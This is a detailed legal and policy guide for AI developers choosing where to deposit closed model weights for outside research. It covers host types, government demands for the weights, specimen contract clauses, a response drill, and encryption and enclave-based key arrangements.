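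In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security, carrying the weights of o3 in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Scientists first used the model for a wide range of research. In August the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network for weapons research, which cut off a number of ongoing projects.

No official had to order anyone outside the laboratory to act. Los Alamos National Laboratory explained at the time that it had always planned the move, but for the scientists who lost access, it worked much like a freeze. Los Alamos has since planned two more supercomputers, one for less classified science, and Vox cites the interrupted projects as a big reason.

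OpenAI kept more control in its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. It supplies the model only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters, keeps cleared staff involved and says it does not provide "guardrails-off" models, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*. OpenAI argues that this makes its limits more enforceable. If so, such limits are less enforceable on a machine like Venado, where the government has the model weights. The Intercept also learned through a public-records lawsuit that the military was seeking "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

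#### What the standard terms can give away

A developer should read a laboratory's standard terms closely. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) contains a clause for one July 2026 funding call under the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI programme. The clause does not govern OpenAI's deal, but a developer offering weights to a national laboratory could find similar wording in its own contract.

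For open research projects, the government gets unlimited rights in all data participants deliver. For other projects, a company can mark data it developed privately. The government may still copy and use marked data, and may share it with its support contractors, including other Energy Department laboratories, provided they keep it confidential. Model data that the project produces can normally stay protected for up to five years, after which the government has unlimited rights.

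The clause is unclear about deposited weights because one definition of "AI Artifact" covers models, including their weights, that participants create, use or improve in the project, while a later definition covers only what they develop in it. The mark for private data excludes computer software, so a company that calls its weights software to avoid an export rule might be unable to use the mark. A developer would want the agreement to state that it has not delivered the weights to the government.

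The terms also restrict who can do the research. A foreign organisation needs a waiver to take part, and the work must happen in the United States unless an official agrees otherwise. The Energy Department can require a project to drop someone after a security review, and nobody can appeal against the outcome.

Copies of model weights can also move between laboratories. Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore trained a shared model by exchanging weights under a single memorandum, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. That model was their own, but a company that supplies weights to one laboratory could forbid such exchanges in its licence. Without that term, its weights may end up at all three.

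A national laboratory has guards, cleared staff and experience protecting secrets from foreign spies. Using one also doesn't expose an American developer to another government's legal demands. But the developer gives up the chance to contest a demand before the government has the weights, because weights held at the laboratory are already in the government's possession.

### Universities

#### Public records

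Most American states have laws that let anyone request the records of a public body, and public universities normally count as one. The University of Michigan is therefore open to such requests, while Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which are private, generally are not. In Britain the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers both universities and government bodies such as the AI Security Institute.

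The weights are fairly safe from requests under public records laws, which usually exempt trade secrets or information supplied in confidence. In a 2019 case about stores that accept food stamps, the US Supreme Court read the federal exemption to cover commercial information that its owner keeps private and gives the government under an assurance of privacy. In 1998, a federal court in California held that videoconferencing software developed at Sandia was not an agency record, so the federal law did not cover it.

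The paperwork around a deposit is more exposed to disclosure. A competitor or a journalist could ask for the agreement, emails about security problems, or a list of the researchers and their projects. Some states require the university to warn the company before releasing anything, and others leave that to the university. The university may also have to defend a refusal in court. The University of Virginia spent more than three years resisting a request for a climate scientist's emails before the state's supreme court ruled in its favour in 2014.

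Records requests can also help the developer and the public. The Intercept published the Pentagon's request after suing for it under the federal records law, and a developer might one day learn about an order through a records request to a public university, once the secrecy has ended. A private university is the better choice for a company that wants nothing about its deposit to become public.

#### Grants, foreign researchers and lawyers

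Large American research universities depend heavily on federal grants. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze about $2.2 billion of Harvard's grants after the university rejected its demands on matters including hiring and admissions. A federal judge ruled the freeze unlawful that September. Columbia, which had lost about $400 million in grants, agreed in July 2025 to pay more than $200 million in a settlement that restored most of them. Neither dispute concerned AI, but a university president may comply with an informal government request for a model's weights rather than risk the funding of every laboratory on campus.

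The government can also put pressure on a university through its foreign researchers. In May 2025 the Department of Homeland Security tried to end Harvard's right to enrol foreign students, and a judge blocked the move the next day. An export-control letter could similarly bar foreign researchers from a single project. A laboratory whose doctoral students are mostly foreign could then keep the weights but have almost nobody left who is allowed to work on them.

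A university's lawyers mostly handle employment, patents and perhaps a hospital, so a sealed national security order may be new to all of them. Harvard could afford to sue the government, but a smaller state university with an equally good AI group might not be able to.

Despite these weaknesses, a university is the host most likely to admit critics and to publish what they find. A private university with its own machines and a large endowment is probably the best domestic host for independent research.

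### Commercial data centres, foreign institutes and international bodies

A commercial data centre has better lawyers than most universities and a reputation to protect. But an American one is subject to the CLOUD Act, and the big companies operate in many countries, which is how OVHcloud got into legal trouble in Ontario. A data centre has no researchers of its own and usually takes part in a deposit as a university's supplier. This adds a second organisation that can be served with an order, and sometimes another government that can issue one. A company can also go bankrupt or be sold, which may change who controls the disks.

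Foreign institutes differ mainly in who owns them. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so depositing weights there gives them to a second state, while depositing them with a foreign private university only puts them within its government's reach. The institute has strong testers and voluntary agreements with the main developers, and in October 2026 it was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. It tests models without a deposit, and Washington showed in September that it can interrupt even that testing.

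An international organisation's immunity offers the best legal protection against the host state's police, though the organisation can waive it. No existing organisation has the task of holding company models, so using one as a host would first require several years of negotiation.

### The questions in order

A developer or funder can compare hosts by asking the following questions. The early ones are cheap to answer and can end the search.

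1. Can the researchers do the work without a copy? If they can, there is no reason to deposit. If they need a copy but not the newest model, choose an older one before going further.
2. May the developer send the weights to this host, and may the host show them to these researchers? Check the export lists, any letter or informal request, and each researcher's nationality. If the answer depends on a licence, get it before signing.
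3. Which governments does the host add? Subtract those that can already reach the developer or its existing copies. If none remain, go to question 5.
4. What can each added government demand? Prefer a country where a judge examines the order before officials get the file and where the developer will probably find out.
5. Does a government own the host or pay most of its bills? If so, assume that a request will work as well as an order and that the government may change what the host is for.
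6. Would the host resist a demand, and could it afford to? Ask whether it has ever contested one.
7. Can the developer get the copy back or have it deleted, and can the researchers take their results home? Check for export rules on the way out and for courts that cannot order a return.
8. Could enough of the team keep working if either government shut out foreigners?

A bad answer to question 2 rules out the host, because sending it the weights would be illegal. Bad answers to later questions count against the host, which the developer then has to compare with the next candidate and with making no deposit. If every host does badly, the developer can return to question 1 and offer an older model.

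### Four cases

#### A US developer and a US national laboratory

If the laboratory wants to test how a model handles classified data, its scientists need a copy of the weights, because the data cannot go to the company. Nothing crosses a border and the deposit exposes the weights to no additional government, but the answer to question 5 is the worst possible, because the host is the government. The company also may not get the copy back. If its agreement is with the government itself, an American court will normally award money for a breach rather than order the government to return the weights.

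A deposit makes sense for this project because the government wants the research. The laboratory would be a poor host for independent work, because most outside researchers could not get access. The answer to question 8 could change that. If the laboratory offered an unclassified machine, open to foreign academics, and promised in writing not to reassign it, independent researchers would have a reasonable host with excellent security. The answer to question 5 could instead make a deposit a bad choice. A developer that forbids certain military uses, as Anthropic did, should not put its weights on a machine owned by the government that disputes those limits.

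#### A US developer and a British institute

The AI Security Institute mainly tests new models, which it can do through the developer's own servers, so the search for a host normally ends at question 1. If the Institute wanted to study a model's internals for several years, the US government might object to the export of the weights, and given that government's September request, the developer would be wise to ask it first. The British government could also use its broad powers to order copies in secret. The developer's means of getting the weights back would be weak too, because under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 an English court cannot order the government to return them in an ordinary contract case, only declare that it should.

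The developer should keep the institute as a tester but not give it a copy of a current model. The developer could reasonably deposit a model it is about to retire, since the institute may otherwise be unable to repeat its own tests. The answer to Question 3 could make the choice much closer. If the developer already runs the current model in a British data centre, giving the institute a copy would not expose the weights to another government's legal powers, and the choice would depend on whether the developer trusts the institute.

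#### A US developer and a Geneva foundation

A private Swiss foundation has no government owner and can admit researchers whom an American laboratory would turn away. It has legal immunity only if the Swiss government grants it, as happened with Gavi, the Geneva vaccine foundation. Otherwise, Swiss prosecutors could order it to produce the weights, and a small foundation would probably have a small legal budget.

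Whether this is better than an American university depends first on whether the United States can reach the foundation (question 3). If the foundation rents machines from Microsoft or its administrators live in Boston, both governments can reach the copy and the American university is safer. If it owns its machines and employs only people based in Switzerland, the choice depends on how likely a Swiss demand is. In peacetime, a Swiss demand for a company's model may be quite unlikely.

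Question 8 then matters most. For a team of American citizens, the Geneva foundation offers little that a private American university does not. If half the team are foreigners who could lose access under the next export letter, the foundation is the better choice, provided the weights arrive before the letter. The letter could still stop the developer from helping the team, and if it named the foundation, American suppliers would probably comply.

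#### A French developer and a US university

The same argument gives a French company reason to choose a host in France. A deposit in Boston would also put the weights within reach of the United States government, which could freeze them as foreign property or stop them from going back to Paris. If the Commerce Department ever required a licence for the model, the developer's own French engineers would need one to look at it in Boston.

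The developer would do better with a French university, or with the national research computing centre near Paris if the developer accepts a state host. The American researchers could travel there or work remotely. France's intelligence services could copy the weights at either site, but they could already do that at the developer's offices.

The answer to question 3 can reverse this. A French company that sells to American customers may already run its model in an American data centre. The United States can then freeze or demand that copy whether or not the Boston university hosts the model. Using the university adds another party that could receive an order, but doesn't expose the weights to another government. The developer could accept the university, preferably a private one, and would mainly need to know how hard the university's lawyers would fight an order.

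## Contract terms for government demands, and what to do when one arrives

After choosing a host, a developer still has to agree with it on what the host will do when an official asks for the weights. Their agreement does not bind the government. A host cannot refuse a valid court order on the grounds that it promised the developer it would, and a court will not award damages for breaking such a promise.

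Choosing a foreign governing law doesn't change this. In *Ralli Bros v Compañía Naviera Sota y Aznar* (1920), an English firm had hired a Spanish ship to carry jute to Barcelona, and a Spanish decree then capped freight charges below the agreed price. English law governed the contract, but the English court refused to make the firm pay the excess because paying it in Spain was illegal. An English judge would probably treat a Zurich host's promise to defy a Swiss order the same way.

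The contract can control the choices the host still has. Some requests from officials are not binding, some orders can be challenged, and many ask for more than the official needs. The host also decides whether to call the developer before it starts copying. A court can enforce terms about these choices because the host can follow them without breaking the law.

### The EU's standard clauses as a model

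Companies that send personal data out of the European Union often use the standard contractual clauses, which the European Commission published in 2021. The full text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Commission rewrote the clauses after the EU's highest court struck down a data agreement with the United States in 2020, largely because of American surveillance powers. The clauses cover personal data, so they don't apply to most weights, but a developer and a host can adapt them by replacing "data exporter" with the developer and "data importer" with the host.

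Under clause 14, both parties confirm that they have no reason to believe the law or practice of the importer's country will stop the importer from keeping its promises. They must support this with a written assessment of where the data will sit, who will handle it, what officials can demand and which technical safeguards apply. If the law changes, or an order shows the assessment was wrong, the importer must tell the exporter promptly. The exporter then looks for a remedy, suspends the transfer if it finds none, and may end the contract.

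Under Clause 15, the importer must tell the exporter which authority made the demand, what it asked for, on what legal basis, and how the importer answered. If the law forbids telling the exporter, the importer must try to get the ban lifted and keep a record of its attempts. It must check whether the demand is lawful, challenge it if there are reasonable grounds to think it is not, and ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. Any response to the demand may disclose only the minimum permissible.

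Under a footnote to clause 14, the absence of past demands on a host counts as evidence only if the importer has kept continuous records, a senior manager has certified them, and public information about the same sector is consistent with them. Deposits of closed weights have almost no history, so the absence of past demands shows very little.

Ireland's data protection authority has tested the clauses, which require companies to examine foreign law but cannot change it, in two large cases. In May 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' Facebook data to the United States under the clauses. It found that the clauses and Meta's extra safeguards did not make up for what American law allowed. In 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because the company had not shown that European data was adequately protected when staff in China could access it.

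They also leave gaps for a weight deposit. Clause 15 is about disclosure, so it says nothing specific about an order to run, retrain or freeze a model. It covers binding requests and not informal ones. It does not settle who pays for a challenge, or what happens if someone buys the host. A broad definition closes the first two gaps:

> "Demand" means any request or order from a public authority to copy, use, alter, freeze, keep, move or withhold the Weights, whether or not it is binding.

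### Terms for a deposit agreement

The specimen wording here is only a starting point, and lawyers in both countries would need to fit it to local law.

#### Ownership

> The Developer owns the Weights and every copy, including fine-tuned versions. The Host may use them only for the Research and may not transfer them.

An owner can object in court, claim compensation, and ask for its property back if the host goes bankrupt. The ownership clause also helps a host tell officials that it has no right to supply the weights. If the clause didn't mention fine-tuned versions, a university might claim those as its own research output.

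The one drawback of ownership for a foreign developer is that it lets the US Treasury freeze weights held in Boston as foreign property. Few companies would give up ownership of a frontier model to avoid that risk.

#### Notice before compliance

> The Host shall give no public authority access to the Weights unless the law compels it. The Host shall tell the Developer of any Demand within one hour, and before complying, unless the law forbids this.

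The first sentence may be the most valuable in the agreement, because a university president who hands over weights after an informal call from a ministry has breached it and cannot claim that the law required the handover.

The EU clauses require notice "promptly", which is too loose for a file that someone can copy in half an hour, so the agreement should name a telephone number that the developer answers day and night. If an order forbids notice, the agreement should require the host to ask the court to lift the ban, and to ask again whenever the ban comes up for renewal.

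#### A duty to challenge, and who pays

> The Host shall challenge any Demand for a copy of the Weights unless independent counsel advises in writing that a challenge has no reasonable prospect of success. The Developer shall pay the reasonable cost.

This is stricter than clause 15, which lets the importer decide whether the request looks unlawful. The developer pays because it has the most to lose. But a host under a non-disclosure order can't send the developer a bill without revealing why. The developer can avoid this by paying a law firm an annual retainer to act for the host, with a fee that stays the same whether or not a demand arrives. The firm will also already know the agreement and the machines when a demand comes.

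The host may also ask the developer to cover any fines. A court might refuse to enforce a promise to pay fines for deliberate disobedience, so the developer should limit its promise to legal costs.

#### Least disclosure

> The Host shall disclose no more than the Demand requires. Before producing a copy of the Weights, it shall offer to run tests on them under the authority's supervision.

Many investigators need an answer about the model rather than the model itself. For example, if police suspect that a file on someone's laptop is a stolen copy, the host can calculate a hash of its own file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. The police then hash the suspect's file, and matching codes show that the files are the same. If the thief has altered the weights even slightly, the codes won't match, and the host and police need to compare the files more closely on the host's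 premises.

#### Regular reports that no demand has come

> On the first working day of each month, a director of the Host shall, if it is true, state in writing that the Host received no Demand in the previous month.

A warrant canary is a regular statement by the host that it has received no secret government demands. If the host comes under a non-disclosure order, it stops making the statement, and the developer can infer that it may have received one. Reddit said in its 2014 transparency report that it had never received a national security letter or a secret intelligence court order. It left that sentence out of the next year's report, and its chief executive said that lawyers had advised him not to comment.

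The legal standing of these statements is doubtful. The argument for them is that a government may order someone to keep quiet but not to lie, and in the United States the First Amendment supports this. No American court appears to have ruled on the argument. In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), a federal appeals court let the government stop Twitter from publishing exact figures for the national security demands it had received, so judges may not be sympathetic. In Britain, revealing a surveillance warrant is a crime, and a silence that both sides arranged in advance looks much like doing so. Australia forbids statements about whether certain warrants against journalists exist.

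When Reddit stopped stating that it had received no secret government demands, millions of users learned that one of them might be under investigation. If a host holds only one deposit of weights, withholding such a statement would tell the developer almost everything, which gives a judge more reason to treat the silence as disclosure. A clause requiring these statements is worth having only for demands that the host may lawfully mention, and the host should take legal advice before it signs or withholds a statement under a secrecy order.

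#### Return or deletion on listed triggers

> The Host shall delete the Weights six months after delivery unless the Developer renews the deposit. The Developer may require earlier return or deletion if a Trigger occurs. These duties are suspended if the Host has received a Demand or has reason to expect one.

The triggers would include a new law that widens the host state's powers, a change in ownership of the host or its cloud supplier, the administrators' move to another country, and sanctions against the host. A busy developer may miss these events, but the six-month expiry applies even if nobody notices them.

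A government demand should never trigger deletion of the weights. Under the EU clauses, an order to disclose data can lead the exporter to end the contract, and the importer must then return or delete all the data unless local law forbids it. A host that deleted weights because police had asked for them might be committing a crime. For the same reason, a missing monthly statement should not trigger automatic deletion.

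If the host rents its machines, the agreement can adapt clause 9. The host's contract with its supplier would then let the developer instruct the supplier directly to return or erase the weights if the host became insolvent or ceased to exist.

#### Governing law, arbitration and immunity

> Arbitrators sitting in [a third country] shall decide any dispute. Either party may ask any competent court for urgent measures.

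The EU clauses send disputes to the courts of a member state. Arbitration works better for a cross-border deposit, because more than 170 countries have agreed under the 1958 New York Convention to enforce each other's arbitral awards. Courts can refuse to enforce an award that offends public policy, and a Swiss court might well refuse one that punished a host for obeying a Swiss prosecutor. The second sentence matters because the weights could leak before arbitrators are appointed. Many American state universities won't accept foreign law or arbitration, because state law limits what they can agree to.

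A host that is part of a state needs one more clause:

> The Host waives any immunity from suit, from orders to return or delete the Weights, and from enforcement.

States generally have immunity in other countries' courts, with exceptions that often include commercial contracts. The clause lists three things because the law treats them separately. A British court, for example, normally cannot order a foreign state to do anything other than pay money unless the state has agreed in writing. The person who signs must also have the power to waive immunity. Only Congress can waive the US government's immunity, so a laboratory official's signature does not waive it. American state universities often share their state's immunity from damages claims in federal court.

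A waiver of sovereign immunity lets the developer sue the state as a party to the contract, but it does not limit what the state's police or intelligence services may demand.

### Why a damages claim may fail

If the host gives an agency a copy of the weights, the copy leaks, and the developer sues the host for breach of confidence, the host will first argue that the law required it to hand over the file. A British warrant probably gives the host a complete defence. Courts elsewhere reach much the same result by refusing to enforce illegal promises.

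The host may also rely on the contract's force majeure clause, which excuses a party when outside events prevent it from performing. Standard versions list acts of government. Eastern Air Lines discovered how wide such wording can be when it sued McDonnell Douglas for delivering jets late during the Vietnam War. The contracts excused delays caused by "governmental priorities", but officials had mostly put pressure on manufacturers without issuing formal orders. A federal appeals court held in 1976 that the excuse also covered informal but coercive pressure, according to LexPlug's *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corp*. A host with the same clause could hand over weights after a threatening phone call and owe the developer nothing. A narrower clause prevents this:

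> An act of government excuses the Host only if it is a binding order and the Host has met its duties of notice, challenge and least disclosure.

The way Eastern complained also hurt its case. The opinion, which Justia reproduces, describes letters and conversations about the delays from 1966 onwards, but the airline did not present a formal claim until May 1969. The court held that a buyer must tell the seller that it considers the contract broken, even if both know the delivery is late, and that a jury could find Eastern had not done so. That rule covers sales of goods and may not apply to a deposit. Still, a developer that learns of a handover should tell the host in writing the same day that it considers the handover a breach.

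#### Section 707

Section 707 of the Defense Production Act gives a further defence to a host that obeys an order under the Act, but the scope of that defence is less certain than the wording suggests.

The question arose over Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military sprayed in Vietnam. The government had used the Act to make chemical companies produce it. Veterans who blamed the chemical for their illnesses sued the companies, which settled and then asked the government to reimburse them. The Supreme Court rejected their claim in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996). It held that section 707 gives "immunity, not indemnity", so a company that has to pay despite the defence can't recover the money from the government.

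The Justice Department argued in its brief that section 707 shields a company only from customers whose orders it displaced or delayed to fill the government's. On that reading, a developer whose weights a host copied could still sue, because its claim would not be about a displaced or delayed order. The Supreme Court left the point undecided in a footnote. The section's text covers "any act or failure to act", which favours the host, but a developer could cite the Justice Department's argument in response.

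This uncertainty gives a host reason to want clear terms. The host may face a claim from the developer and have no right to recover from the government, so it could reasonably ask the developer to release it from liability for obeying an order. The developer can agree, on condition that the host followed the notice and challenge clauses.

#### What a host could pay

A university could not compensate a developer for the loss of a model that cost a billion dollars to train, and most universities will insist on a liability cap. The developer may do better with a fixed payment for each procedural failure, such as $500,000 if the university hands over a copy without first calling the developer when the law allowed it to call. Courts refuse to enforce sums out of proportion to the interest they protect, so the figure has to be defensible.

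A federal laboratory can promise even less. *Hercules* explains that the Anti-Deficiency Act bars agencies from committing money Congress has not provided, which generally rules out open-ended promises to cover someone's losses. Some statutes allow exceptions, mainly for defence and nuclear contractors. A developer that receives such a promise from a national laboratory should ask which statute authorises it.

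### Investment treaties

If a foreign developer recovers nothing under the contract, it may be able to claim against the host state. Many countries have signed treaties that let investors from one country take the other's government to arbitration, outside that government's courts, if it expropriates their property without compensation or treats them unfairly. After the Dutch order over Nexperia, its Chinese owner gave notice that it might bring such a claim.

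No usable treaty covers most of the deposits considered here. The United States has no treaty with Britain, Switzerland, France or the Netherlands that lets investors bring such claims, and its current trade agreement with Canada no longer allows them. EU countries ended the treaties among themselves after a 2018 court ruling. An American developer has better chances in Singapore or Bahrain, which have such agreements with the United States.

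The developer would then have to show that it made an investment. Many treaties list intellectual property and contract rights as investments, but tribunals often also look for a contribution of money or assets over several years, some risk, and sometimes a benefit to the host country's economy. A free loan of model weights for research would be a weak case. A developer that had also bought the machines and opened an office would have a stronger one.

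Governments can plead national security, as India did after it cited military needs to cancel a contract that gave the company Devas satellite capacity. In 2016 a tribunal accepted the defence for 60% of the radio spectrum involved and found that India had expropriated the rest. The investors won about $111 million, more than nine years after the cancellation. A state that copied a model for its intelligence services would presumably use the same defence for the whole model.

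Developers sometimes consider holding an asset through a subsidiary in a country with a favorable investment treaty. They need to do this before a dispute is foreseeable. In 2015, a tribunal threw out Philip Morris's claim over Australia's cigarette packaging law because the company had moved its Australian business to a Hong Kong subsidiary too late.

Claims like these cost millions of dollars and take years, and none would make the weights secret again. They are mainly useful before a government acts, when a ministry's lawyers may advise caution because a treaty applies.

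### The response drill

The host should rehearse its response with the developer at least once a year, using a mock order. The steps below assume a written demand. If agents arrive with a search warrant, the host must let them in, and can only check the warrant, call its lawyer and note what they take.

1. *Authenticate.* Call the agency on a number from its public website, never the one in the letter, and check the case number with the court. Criminals have used hacked police email accounts to send fake emergency requests, and Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had handed over customer data in response to some.
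2. *Read the scope and secrecy terms.* Establish whether the document is an order or a request, whom it names, what it wants done with the weights and by when. Check whether it forbids disclosure or only asks for discretion.
3. *Preserve.* Switch off scheduled deletion for everything the demand might cover, including logs and fine-tuned versions. Record the hash of each file.
4. *Notify.* Call the developer if the law allows it. If it doesn't, call the law firm on retainer and nobody else.
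5. *Narrow.* Offer supervised tests in place of a copy, or one version instead of all of them. If the authority insists on a copy, ask it to agree in writing where it will store the file, who will have access and when it will delete it.
6. *Seek review.* Ask a court to cancel or limit the order, and to suspend it while the judge decides.
7. *Comply.* If no court intervenes, produce what the order requires and nothing more. Mark the file as a trade secret, encrypt it for the journey and get a signed receipt.
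8. *Record.* Write down every call, decision and time. If an order forbids disclosure, put its expiry date in the diary and tell the developer when it ends.

Step 6 is a good reason not to skip step 4, because the developer may be able to appeal sooner than the host, but only if it knows about the subpoena. In the United States, someone who loses a challenge to a grand jury subpoena usually cannot appeal without first disobeying it and being held in contempt, which few universities would risk for another organisation's file. In *Perlman v. United States* (1918), a court clerk was holding Perlman's exhibits, and the Supreme Court allowed Perlman to appeal at once because the clerk was unlikely to risk contempt for him. Appeals courts have since disagreed about how widely this exception applies.

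### Deleting or moving weights after a demand

If a developer responds to a demand by having the host delete its copy of the weights, the deletion may be illegal. In the United States, destroying or concealing a record to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison, and the offense can apply before any subpoena arrives if the person expects an investigation. Defying an order in force is contempt. In Britain, the ban on destroying material starts as soon as the host has notice of a police application for it.

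Sending the file abroad is no safer, since it may also count as concealment. The developer's instructions give the host no defence, and a developer that deletes the copy remotely may itself commit the offence. If software deletes the weights automatically when it detects a demand, the people who set it up have left written proof of their intent.

Routine deletion is much easier to defend if the parties set an expiry date at signing and the host applies it to every deposit, not just when a demand arrives. The host has to suspend scheduled deletion once it expects a demand. In 2001, as regulators began to look into Enron, its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, reminded staff to follow the firm's document policy, and they destroyed large quantities of paper. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction. The Supreme Court observed that such policies are ordinarily legitimate and overturned the conviction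 in 2005 because the judge had told the jury too little about criminal intent, but by then the firm had almost ceased to exist.

### Ninety minutes to comply

In June 2026, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes, starting early on a Friday evening. A host with only that long could still do most of the drill, but how it should use the time depends on the order it receives.

| Minutes | Order to shut out foreign researchers | Order to produce a copy |
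|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Call the agency back; call the lawyer | Call the agency back; call the lawyer |
| 10–20 | Read the order; stop scheduled deletion | Read the order; stop scheduled deletion |
| 20–30 | Call the developer; suspend the accounts | Call the developer, if the law allows |
| 30–60 | Ask the agency what counts as access | Offer supervised tests; ask for more time; file for an emergency suspension |
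| 60–90 | Confirm compliance in writing, reserving the right to object | Wait for the judge, and copy as late as possible |

A host loses little by suspending accounts first and arguing afterwards, because it can suspend them in minutes and restore them the next day, but it cannot take back a copy of the weights. It should therefore know how long its own network needs to send the file. At 10 gigabits per second, a 2-terabyte model takes about 27 minutes, so the host must start by minute 63 to meet a 90-minute deadline. At half that speed it must start by minute 37, which leaves very little time to find a judge on a Friday night. Federal courts keep a judge on call for emergencies, but the host's lawyer would need a draft application that is ready except for the details of the order.

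An American subpoena normally allows days or weeks to comply, and a judge is likely to look harshly on an agency that demanded a frontier model in 90 minutes without an emergency. British warrants can take effect as soon as officials serve them.

The host can prepare most of this in advance. After the June order, the law firm Baker McKenzie advised companies to know which team members could keep using a restricted model, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also identifies a need for controls based on users' nationality. A host can put foreign researchers in their own login group so an administrator can suspend their access with one command. Baker McKenzie also suggests planning around several models so work can continue if one becomes unavailable. For researchers, that might mean keeping an open-weight model ready, although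 studying it won't answer questions about the closed one.

### Litigation or negotiation

HSF Kramer concludes from the June dispute that cooperating with the government may bring faster and better results than suing it. But that conclusion is based on one case, and a university has less to offer the government than Anthropic had.

Negotiation's speed advantage is also smaller than it looks. Anthropic's lawsuits over the Pentagon's supply-chain designations got one designation blocked within weeks, about as quickly as its June negotiation worked, though months of uncertainty followed. The lawsuits also produced rulings that can be cited for or against other companies, whereas the June settlement left the legal question open.

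If the government demands a copy of the weights, the host does best to file in court first and negotiate while the judge considers the case, since a delay of even a few days does the agency little harm in most investigations. If the government demands a limit on who may use the model, negotiating first usually makes more sense, because the host still has the weights if the talks fail. It can offer better login records, a security inspection or the temporary removal of particular researchers.

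The agreement should also settle who is allowed to make a deal, because the host may trade away something that belongs to the developer:

> The Host shall not settle a Demand without the Developer's consent, unless the law forbids it to ask.

The developer's interests also differ from the researchers'. The partial deal Anthropic got on 26 June, for example, did not help users abroad. A funder paying for foreign researchers to use the deposit should ask for a right to be consulted before the developer accepts terms like those.

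## Encryption and key arrangements that limit what a host can hand over

Once a host has lost its challenge in court, only limits on what it can produce still protect the weights. If the host stores only encrypted weights and has never had the key, it can obey an order in full and still give officials nothing they can run. Officials can then demand the key from whoever has it, so the developer has to consider which governments can compel that person.

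The EU privacy regulators' joint board, the EDPB (2021), recommends extra safeguards for personal data that companies send to countries with strong surveillance powers. It counts encryption of stored data as effective if the keys stay solely with the exporter, or with someone the exporter trusts in Europe or in a country whose privacy law the EU has approved. But it could think of no technical measure that would work when the recipient must read the data to process it.

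For now, deposited weights must be decrypted before researchers can run the model. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are not yet mature enough for large models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Encryption can therefore protect the stored copy, but a running copy needs other protection.

### Storage under a developer-held key

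Before delivery, the developer encrypts the weights with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a master key that stays on a key server, a machine that decrypts data for approved users but never releases the master key. The host receives the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key, but cannot decrypt either without the server.

The location of the server determines who can receive an order for the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three options:

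- *The cloud company that runs the model.* This is the most convenient choice, but the cloud company can technically reach the key, so its home government may be able to as well.
- *The developer's own machine.* An order must then go to the developer, which has to build and defend the server itself.
- *Protected hardware at the host.* Nobody at the host or the developer can read the key, but the machine sits in the host state.

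Anyone who can edit the server's list of approved users can add themselves and decrypt the weights. A government therefore needs to compel only one such employee, so the developer should know where each of them lives.

Under the American control test, a right to obtain something can be enough for a court to order its production. The deposit agreement should therefore give the host a right to run research sessions but no right to demand the key.

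Encrypting the stored copy also makes deletion easier to verify. When a deposit ends, the developer can destroy the master key and every encrypted copy of the data key held outside the host, which makes forgotten backups unreadable unless someone has kept the data key. Destroying the keys does not affect readable copies made earlier. An agency can also keep the encrypted file for years in case the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption, so even unreadable weights are worth guarding.

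### Releasing the key to protected hardware

Protected hardware, meaning a secure enclave like the one in OpenMined's trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, can shield a running copy from the host. For a deposit, the developer would release the key only after the hardware proves what it is running:

1. The host starts a program that both sides have approved inside the enclave.
2. The hardware calculates a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the chip maker built in. Engineers call this attestation.
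3. The key server checks the signature, compares the hash with its approved list and confirms that the statement is recent.
4. If everything matches, the server sends the data key in a form that only this enclave can read.
5. The program decrypts the weights and runs the model for researchers.

If a government orders the host to add a function that copies out the weights, the program's hash changes and the server withholds the key. This works only if the approved program has no such function already, so both sides should read its source code, build it separately and check that the builds match.

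In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published an open standard for this process that lets the developer withdraw access later. OPAQUE says it tested the exchange on an Nvidia H100, but Help Net Security notes that the public test suite uses synthetic evidence and skips the cryptographic checks on the GPU, the chip that runs the model.

In August 2026, two outside evaluators, the nonprofit AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tested Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in enclaves without seeing its weights, and Google did not see their questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. This is better evidence than OpenMined's earlier trial with Anthropic, which used GPT-2, a small public model. But Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models. The enclaves also ran on Google's own cloud, so the trial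 did not test whether an enclave protects weights from another institution that operates the machines.

The evaluators also needed only questions and answers, but researchers who study a model's internals need activations to leave the enclave. Anything that leaves could contain pieces of the weights, and Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of a model.

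A developer can limit this risk by capping daily output. At 10 gigabytes a day, a program secretly sending out a 2-terabyte model would need 200 days. The cap would also restrict research, especially broad searches. If the model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, recording every layer takes 2 megabytes per token, so the cap allows only 5,000 tokens a day, or a few thousand words. Researchers who record a single layer could cover 500,000 tokens a day.

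### Short sessions

The developer can also release the key for a fixed period, such as eight hours. When the period ends, the program stops, the machine clears its memory, and the host again has only encrypted files. With two eight-hour sessions a week, the weights are readable for 16 hours, or about 10% of the time.

Short sessions help most against a sudden seizure, because agents who take the disks when no session is running get nothing readable. Short sessions help less against an agency that can wait for the next one. To reduce that risk, the developer can keep the key server offline between sessions and have each key release approved by a person, who can ask why a session is running at an unusual hour.

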